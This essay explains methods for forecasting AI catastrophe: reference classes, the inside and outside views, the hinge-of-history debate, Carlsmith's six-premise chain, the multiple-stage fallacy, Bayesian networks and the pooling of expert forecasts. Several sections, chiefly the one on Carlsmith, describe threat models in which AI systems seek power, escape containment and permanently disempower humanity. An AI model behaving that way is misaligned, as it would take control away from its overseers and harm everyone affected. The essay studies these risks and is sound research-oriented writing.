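Davidson's forecast of when AGI might arrive relied partly on reference classes, such as past attempts at ambitious technology. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within a class. Forecasters can use the same method to estimate what AGI would do once it existed, such as whether it would wipe out humanity or take over its resources. For those questions, the past cases are much less similar, because humans have never met anything more intelligent than themselves.

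Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued in 1993 for taking the outside view when forecasting. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives their example of a team estimating how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the team's members and its plan, while one taking the outside view looks up how long past teams took over similar curricula. Kahneman and Lovallo held that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic answer if people use both methods with equal skill. A plan leaves out illnesses, arguments and changes of mind, but past teams' completion times include the delays these caused.

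Every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons, for example, belongs to the classes of both smokers and marathon runners. An insurer would like to use the records of people who are both, but may have only a few such records. The problem is worse for AGI, which is an invention, a product and perhaps something like a new species, because no past case is all three.

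### Freitas-Groff's reference classes for AGI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of base-rate estimates from six reference classes. Some were for human extinction, and others were for what he called takeover, the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control.

Freitas-Groff thought the most informative class was newly dominant species. Its base rate, which comes from a single episode, depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. After humans spread around the world, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out. If the class contains only humans, the base rate is 50%. But there are eight living great ape species, and he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Spreading the same extinctions over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

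Humans took thousands of years to do the damage, so he also had to guess how fast AGI would act. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would be no faster than a biological species, and would therefore cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that within fifty years AGI would do as much computation as humans had done in their whole history.

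His second choice of reference class was known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. He suspected that their rates are too low for AGI, because a machine with goals might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. The rates could also be too high, because scientists have studied those threats closely and the danger from AGI is less well established. He gave the remaining classes far less weight. Product defect rates ranged from 0.02% for American meat recalled in 2021 to 58.5% for car models recalled within fifty years, but hardly any of these defects resemble a catastrophe. For current AI systems, he tried to extrapolate from a few dozen fatal incidents at most to one that kills eight billion people, but none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data.

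Within each class he started from equal weights, reduced them for estimates that nearly duplicated each other, and occasionally raised one on intuition. These are the results for extinction in the first fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
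| Product defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in its class, which is impossible for an average. A later part of the document also gives different figures for the species class, 8.24% and 0.91%. Freitas-Groff described the work as rough and non-academic.

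The prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1/10,000 to 1/6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The fifty years begin when AGI arrives, so these figures apply to 2070 only if AGI arrives very soon. A forecaster who doubts that should lower them.

Freitas-Groff's prior for AGI taking control of human resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%. He was surprised that takeover was so much more likely than extinction. But control in this sense need not be a disaster. One of his reference classes was governments and corporations, on the theory that a large organisation is more intelligent than any of its members. The American government's spending equals 44% of national output, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state, yet most of them would not say their country has taken over from humanity.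 Freitas-Groff also averaged these shares with a different kind of quantity, the probability that a major invention transforms the world, which he put at about 14%.

### What averages and zero counts do to the result

For the species class, the arithmetic mean is almost 13 times the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so the largest ones dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which gives very small estimates much more influence. (Freitas-Groff applied it to odds, then converted back to probabilities.) Take the three rates for megafauna:

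arithmetic mean = (50% + 6.25% + 0.11%)/3 = 18.8%

geometric mean of odds = (1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) = 0.042, or a probability of 4.0%

If the smallest rate were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.9%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate in the class.

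By the ordinary rules of probability, a forecaster who thinks that exactly one of the three rates is right for AGI, and that each is equally likely to be it, should use the arithmetic mean. The answer then depends heavily on how seriously the forecaster takes the human case. The geometric mean suits someone who treats the three rates as rough measurements of a single quantity, each off by some unknown factor. The great ape and primate rates are not measurements of this kind, so the arithmetic mean is easier to defend for this class.

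Past inventions have never caused human extinction, but that class still gave a rate of up to 6%. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which works as if we had added half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After n cases without the event, it puts the chance in the next case at

0.5/(n + 1)

Judging from his figures, he counted nine categories of invention that people might once have feared would end humanity, which gives a rate of 0.5/10, or 5%. Counting individual inventions gives about 81 cases and a rate of 0.6%, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior and on what counts as one case. The record itself is weak evidence. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Also, anyone alive to count will find no human extinctions, whatever the true rate was. Freitas-Groff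 raises a similar worry about the known natural threats.

### The record of failed predictions

People who expect the world to go on much as before can use predictions of upheaval as their own reference class. The economist Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed one version that includes every occasion when someone predicted an event they said was unprecedented.

That class includes some failed predictions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth continued to accelerate. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. In the 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists trains, bicycles, nuclear power and genetically modified crops among the technologies that people thought were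 more dangerous than they were.

We can't get a base rate from these examples, because a list of famous false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved right. MacAskill calls them anecdotes and asks for a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. Forecasting tournaments are a fairer test, since they score forecasts of "no change" against what happened. The history of AI contains fewer false alarms than people tend to assume. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) cites a review which found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

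"Much as before" is also ambiguous, because it depends on how much of the past we include. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and if that continues, growth will not become explosive. But over the whole of economic history, growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, points to a model that extends this acceleration and reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He took the two centuries of steady growth as a reason to be especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036, though not of its arrival later in the century.

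### Whether this century is likely to be the pivotal one

Another argument for the status quo is that civilisation may last for millions of centuries and only one of them can be the most important, so any given century probably isn't. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, made a similar calculation for people, measuring their influence by how much expected good a unit of resources does when spent directly in their time. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, and we have no reason to place ourselves anywhere in particular among them, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

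Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance by the usual standard has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a pivotal century consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened, and he doubts that they should count for millions of times as much as a good trial.

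MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the hinge of history fishy. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody who sees a jumbled pack concludes that the dealer forgot to shuffle. People do conclude that when every suit is in perfect order, because a forgotten shuffle is a plausible alternative to an astonishing coincidence. Similarly, if we seem to be living at the hinge of history, the plausible alternative is that we have made a mistake, as others have before us. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin, whom he advised, to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

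In the blog post, MacAskill supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had evidence as convincing as ours that their own time was pivotal. That limits the likelihood ratio to about 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential century to a posterior of 1 in 1,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the prior should not be uniform over time. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one group's values can each happen only once. An early event rules out a later one, so early centuries are more likely to contain it. If the chance were 1% in each century that had not yet seen such an event, the first century would have a 1% chance of containing it, the hundredth 0.37%, and the thousandth almost none. Ord did not claim to know the true rate, so he used the Jeffreys prior. Our species has lived through about 2,000 centuries without such an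 event, which gives a chance of 1/4,002 for the next century. Ord preferred to count human lives instead of years. Since roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, this raises the chance to about 1/40.

MacAskill objected that this prior is very sensitive to the choice of reference class, and the hundredfold jump from centuries to lives supports this. He also pointed out that the prior would have led people to expect the pivotal time long ago. The Jeffreys prior gives 2,000 uneventful centuries a probability of only about 1.3%. Ord accepted that a record like this counts against such a prior, but thought it did not rule the prior out.

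Karnofsky replied with facts anyone can observe. Humans spent most of their history in tiny populations with little technological progress, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. He therefore thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance to the launch of a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century. He added that the economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and that its current growth rate can't last more than about another 80 centuries. AI research is younger still, as Davidson emphasised in his report on priors for AGI.

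The evidence needed depends enormously on which of these priors one accepts:

| Prior that the present is pivotal | After a likelihood ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, 2020) | 0.000003% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4,002 (Ord, counting centuries) | 0.07% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 in 40 (Ord, counting lives) | 7% | 72% |

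The rows concern slightly different claims. MacAskill asks who can do the most good, Ord asks when a decisive event will happen, and Karnofsky asks which century will launch an interstellar civilisation. The answers can differ because an event could settle the whole future in a century when nobody understood how to influence it.

The two sides are closer than the table suggests. MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual, and regards its rapid growth as the best argument that it is pivotal. He grants that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within our own 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 each, the same as Karnofsky's starting point. To get from there to Karnofsky's estimate of a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century,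 the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. Karnofsky agrees that this is a real burden. The disagreement is therefore about whether the specific evidence on AI is that strong, and a prior of 1 in 100 million should play no part in it.

MacAskill's calculation also does not give a low prior for extinction, because it assumes that a hundred trillion people are still to come, which would be false if AI killed everyone this century. Ord similarly objected that a prior based on a vast future seems to prove that we are safe but actually assumes that we survive. MacAskill's argument is properly aimed at people who claim both that this century is decisive and that an enormous future will follow it.

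### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that the claim has a low prior probability, so his demand for strong evidence follows from Bayes' rule, and the question is why the prior should be low.

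He has four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after allowing for inflation.
- One slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.
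- Chips need energy, factories and capital, and their transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

If the claim is extraordinary because of these obstacles, Thorstad can count them in the prior or as evidence against the hypothesis, but not both.

He invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a performance measure that does rise exponentially, and said nobody had found a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which keeps doubling, is now an obvious candidate.

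That answers the challenge only in part, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Fithian found that on longer tasks, difficulty rises with the logarithm of a task's length, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals could reflect a linear rise in ability. In Thorstad's chess example, the scale has the opposite effect. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is an acceleration on either scale, although METR changed its tasks along the way.

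Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find is about progress per unit of effort, so it could still hold despite METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Effort may have grown even faster. Chips improved exponentially from 1971 to 2014 because companies kept spending more on research, even though the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

The evidence on bottlenecks favours Thorstad. Cotra estimated that researchers' own work might have to speed up tenfold to double the overall pace. If so, and if everything else stays as slow as before, speeding up that work further could not raise the pace beyond about 2.25 times its original level. AI may also speed up the other steps, but that claim needs evidence.

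The 2026 results give the hypothesis more support than it had when Thorstad wrote, mainly by weakening the claim that performance grows only linearly. But they cover the first steps of a process that would have to continue through several orders of magnitude. Thorstad's warning about the population forecast, that growth can accelerate for decades and then level off, also applies to them.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics by Davidson and a co-author, separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. If that is right, a government can accept most of Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion and still have reason to prepare for a dangerously fast rise in AI capabilities.

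### Reference class tennis

A critic of AI forecasts can cite the false alarms about trains, a worried researcher can answer with the extinction of the mammoths, and they can trade examples indefinitely. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger from superintelligence, complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that some people say "outside view" to shut down further argument, as though discussing the details were against the rules. He thought ending the argument was justified only when the evidence settles the matter, as a series of replicated experiments might.

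In the 2005 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky had gone further and denied that there is any outside view of when AI will arrive. He argued that an outside view requires past cases that are almost like repeated draws from a single source. Hanson answered that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI catastrophe has a usable reference class.

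Reference-class forecasting earned its reputation on questions such as how long projects take, where the past cases are about as similar to the new one as they are to each other. The case of mammoth hunters is much less similar to that of AGI. *Taboo "Outside View"* objects that people often extend this good reputation to quite different methods that are also called the "outside view". A loose analogy with the Industrial Revolution, for instance, should get no extra credit for being called that.

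Freitas-Groff replied that base rates should begin a discussion, not end it, and that reference class tennis can still be informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a given answer depends on. In Freitas-Groff's collection, only the megafauna that humans wiped out gave a probability of extinction well above 50%. Someone who puts the probability that high therefore has to explain why AGI resembles the arrival of humans more than that of chimpanzees or nuclear weapons. They might point out that 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared suddenly, against 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. The question then becomes how suddenly AGI will appear, which people can investigate.

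### A procedure for using base rates

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by listing the plausible reference classes before looking at their base rates, writing down a reason for and against each class, reporting the full range of base rates, and then adjusting once for whatever the classes leave out.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AGI would cause human extinction in its first fifty years. They might choose three reference classes: newly dominant species, because AGI could compete with humans for resources; past inventions, because people design and test AGI; and known extinction threats, because killing everyone is hard. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means for these classes are 6.7%, 3.9% and 0.005%, so the highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Weighting the classes at 40%, 30% and 30% gives an average of 3.9%.

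The adjustment should use only facts that played no part in choosing or weighting the classes. If someone gave the species class the most weight because AGI, like humans, would pursue goals, raising the result for that reason would count the same fact twice. A sceptic who included the known threats because most alarms prove false would make the same mistake by halving the result on those grounds. Suppose instead that the forecaster learns that a rival laboratory can reliably detect and shut down a misbehaving system, and judges this evidence twice as probable if humanity will survive as if it will go extinct. The likelihood ratio for extinction is then 1/2, and the estimate falls from 3.9% to 2.0%. Applying the same adjustment to each class separately gives a range from 0.003% to 3.5%. The forecaster should publish that range and the weights along with the 2%, so that a reader who rejects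 one of the classes can redo the calculation without it.

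## Breaking an outcome into steps and combining the estimates

When the closest precedents for an AI catastrophe are mammoth hunting and asteroid impacts, a forecaster may prefer to list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe and estimate the probability of each. Engineers have long used this method for nuclear plants. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller failures.

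The rule for combining the steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of training a model that tries to escape, and a model that tries has a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance of an escape is then 12%. Someone who multiplied the 30% by the overall chance of an escape, 12%, would get 3.6%, because they would have counted the first step twice.

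The rule itself is a theorem. People disagree about whether anyone can fill it in properly for events decades away.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. He worried that AI systems with the wrong objectives would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. He considered only systems that make and carry out plans, have a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that all earlier premises are true.

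| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | His main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove or expose most of the problems |
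| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents might prompt people to act first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | The world might recover control after the first great losses |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He considered these numbers rough. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

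In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about the later premises or about routes the premises don't cover.

A reader can disagree with one number in the chain and keep the rest. Someone who now gives the first premise 95% because of the past five years of progress gets a combined estimate of 7.5%. Someone who thinks governments would respond well to a trillion-dollar accident can lower the probability of the fifth premise.

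### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, advises against using such chains at all, because a forecaster who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave about 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

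Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages from what he believed in 2015 instead of imagining what he would believe after watching Trump win four times. Suppose a forecaster saw a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. But each success is evidence that Trump is strong. After four successes, the probability that he is strong rises to 86%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%. Before the first stage, the chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times the 1.6% found by multiplying six 50% chances.

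Knowing the rule may not be enough to avoid the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, the reader has to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The precautions that people expect today have failed in that world, so the reader should also expect less from the remaining ones. Carlsmith took this into account, writing that things would be "looking dire" by then, but nobody can check whether he adjusted enough in settling on 40%.

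A chain also leaves out every route that skips a step. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump didn't need to get through Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates in the fifth. Carlsmith acknowledges that the product of his estimates is a lower bound for this reason. For instance, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

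His extra percentage point or two is too small if there are many separate routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster needs several conditions at once from models in which any one of several conditions is enough. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe when he should ask how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice of framing can determine the estimate. If safety requires four things to go right and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the probability of safety is only 41%.

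Carlsmith tested his framing by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again as a list of ways humanity could be fine. Both versions gave a risk of about 5%. The agreement is weak support because he deliberately made the numbers consistent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing routes to an outcome, instead of steps, can make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of disaster. If the ten are different descriptions of the same failure, the chance is still 5%.

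Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people avoid extreme numbers. Few forecasters like to say 99%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so every extra step lowers the product. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes the same point about claims that consist of many likely parts. If a forecaster treats 24 parts as independent and gives each one 95%, the whole claim gets only 29%. Each part would need 99.6% for the whole to reach 90%.

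### The conjunction fallacy and the case for chains

People also make the opposite mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy. They judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone, usually because the combination makes a better story. In a 1982 experiment, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although the invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

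People can make the same error with stories about AI takeover. A scenario that names the laboratory, the stolen passwords and the engineered virus is easier to picture than the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, but it must be less probable. Carlsmith had some doubt about his own argument for this reason, since it seemed to him "a very specific way things could go". Writing down a probability for each detail is a good way to avoid this error.

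*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) defends breaking an outcome into steps, after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's stepwise estimate of his chance of being frozen after death and later revived ridiculous. Kaufman agreed that conditioning each step on the earlier ones is hard, but said he had done it. He also said that his result could not come from a wish to be sceptical, because he had wanted the chance to be high enough for him to sign up. He admitted that his first version made one of the errors Yudkowsky described, as it included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

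Kaufman also pointed out that two bad examples are weak evidence about how well a method works in general. To predict how many website visitors will buy something, businesses routinely estimate the share who get past each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. In the online discussion of his post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used chains all the time.

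That record is encouraging, but a business can measure each step on thousands of earlier visitors, and nobody can do this for Carlsmith's premises. His chain is still useful for finding where people disagree. The probability he gets by multiplying the steps is less trustworthy, so a forecaster should compare it with a direct estimate of the outcome and investigate any large gap.

### When each step's probability is uncertain

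A forecaster is seldom sure of the right probability for a step. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. These probabilities may be independent, so that learning one doesn't help us estimate the others, or they may be linked, so that all three are high or all three are low.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that this is the right figure, independent steps | Chance that this is the right figure, steps that stand or fall together |
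|---|---|---|
| 72.9% (all three steps at 0.9) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 8.1% (two at 0.9, one at 0.1) | 3/8 | 0 |
| 0.9% (one at 0.9, two at 0.1) | 3/8 | 0 |
| 0.1% (all three at 0.1) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Mean** | **12.5%** | **36.5%** |

With independent steps, the median is 4.5%, halfway between the two middle figures and barely a third of the mean. One low probability is enough to make the product small, and the other steps can't raise it because no probability exceeds 1.

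If the probabilities of three steps are uncertain but tend to be high or low together, multiplying their averages (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) gives 12.5%, which is too low by a factor of about three. The correct method multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, all three probabilities are probably high, so the second step has a probability of 0.82, and the third, if the second also happens, 0.89. The product of the three is 36.5%.

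### The "Dissolving" essay

A health economist applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's model in the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had named 3% as a probability low enough to change its priorities. The economist asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in the dangers of AI, for the probability of each step if AGI is built. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

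About half the simulated results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Its headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, the same kind of average that very small numbers influenced so much in Freitas-Groff's work.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising because it had a 50% chance. The average is misleading here because the puzzle is about the chance of finding none. In the AI case, the simulated quantities are already probabilities of the event we care about, so averaging them gives the overall probability. If a coin toss decided whether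 the risk was 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe would be 18%.

Anyone who accepts the simulated distribution should use its mean as their probability. That mean was 9.65%, six times the headline estimate. Results of 50% or more alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to it, which is more than the headline estimate.

The same holds for a single choice someone has to make now, if they want the best expected outcome. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a possible loss of $100 billion. With the three independent steps above, the expected loss is 12.5% of $100 billion, or $12.5 billion, so the measure is worth buying. A planner who used the median would put the expected loss at only $4.5 billion and wrongly reject the measure.

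The claim about low-risk worlds is also less robust than it looks. When the economist used only the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, just 35% to 40% of the results fell below 3%. The essay also describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Random mixing treats the steps as independent. If someone thinks alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is hard for reasons that also suggest a hostile system would be hard to contain, the mixing separates estimates that belong together and makes the mean too low.

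The survey also asked for a direct estimate of the catastrophe, so it provides a rough test of the multiple-stage fallacy. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, which the economist took as a sign of consistency. But averaging each step across the group can hide inconsistencies in individual answers. When the economist later multiplied each respondent's answers and averaged the products by their odds, the result was only 2.3%. This suggests that at least some respondents' step-by-step answers multiplied to far less than their direct estimates. A few very low numbers pull the figure down, so it doesn't prove that most respondents were inconsistent.

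### When the whole distribution matters

The spread matters when a planner can learn something before acting. When the steps hold or fail together, the mean probability is 36.5%, so the expected loss is $36.5 billion. If preventing the $100 billion loss would cost $40 billion, a planner who has to decide today should not pay.

Now suppose a year of research would reveal whether the risk is 72.9% or 0.1%, and the measure would still work afterwards. The planner would pay $40 billion in the first case and accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion in the second, for an average of about $20 billion. Waiting therefore saves over $16 billion on average. If the risk were 36.5% with nothing more to learn, waiting would save nothing, even though the mean risk is the same.

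*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, but it does require that research can tell the two apart. The same survey answer of 50% could reflect different views. A respondent may think alignment is either easy or nearly impossible, and experiments might reveal which. Or they may think everything depends on how carefully companies behave in 2040, which no experiment today could settle.

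### What Bayesian networks add

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from each event to the ones it directly affects and a table giving each event's probability for every combination of its causes. A forecaster can turn the three steps above into a network by adding a fourth event, "alignment is hard", with a probability of 50%, and drawing an arrow from it to each step. Each step has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is not. The probability that all three steps happen is then 36.5%. If the first step happens, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 90% by Bayes' rule, and the probability that the other two steps also happen rises to 73%. The forecaster can calculate this update and no longer has to imagine being surprised.

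Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such connections. They give the example of a criminal who sends fraudulent emails and learns from the first hundred failures. A model that treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, would underestimate the risk that one eventually works. They also recommend fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a disaster and can show both alternative causes and causes that must occur together. A fault tree can include routes to the disaster that a single chain leaves out, but only those that somebody has thought of.

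Most of the recent work is about cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that an attempt passes every stage, and the damage if it does. The team first estimated these quantities without AI, using case studies and threat reports. They then asked how the quantities would change for AI systems with given scores on two hacking tests. Nine security experts answered for one of the models, and the team used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The team then sampled at random from the answers to calculate a range of expected yearly damage for each kind of attack.

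In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures mainly so that other experts could say which ones they reject.

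*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous to release without more safeguards. Its worked example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. New test results and reports of real attacks would change the relevant probabilities, and the network would recalculate the overall risk. A company that relies on a fixed test score has no comparable way to account for new evidence about attackers.

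A network needs many more probabilities than a chain. An event with six possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 64 probabilities, one for each combination. Carlsmith needed only six because he followed a single path. If each of his premises could depend on whether every earlier one was true or false, he would have needed 63. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list this growth among the method's main limits, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts. Modellers can leave out arrows to keep the tables small, but every missing arrow is an assumption that two events do not directly affect each other.

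Past incidents can provide at least the starting figures for cyberattacks. Most events in a network for Carlsmith's argument would have no such record, so nearly every number in its tables would be somebody's judgment.

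## Collecting, pooling and testing expert forecasts

Most of the numbers in a model of AI catastrophe depend on someone's judgment, and the way an organiser asks for a judgment can change it. In a structured elicitation, the organiser fixes the wording of the question, has each person answer alone, shows everyone the others' answers and reasons, and then lets them revise. People answer alone first because otherwise the most senior or confident member tends to set the number for the whole group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this solo round for forecasts about human extinction. They had found that even teams of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, struggle to avoid too much conformity.

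The members usually still disagree after revising, so a planner who needs a single number has to pool their forecasts. The choice of pooling rule can change the result by a factor of two or more.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose three experts give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%:

arithmetic mean = (1% + 10% + 50%)/3 = 20%

median = 10%

geometric mean of odds = (1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1)^(1/3) = 0.104, or a probability of 9%

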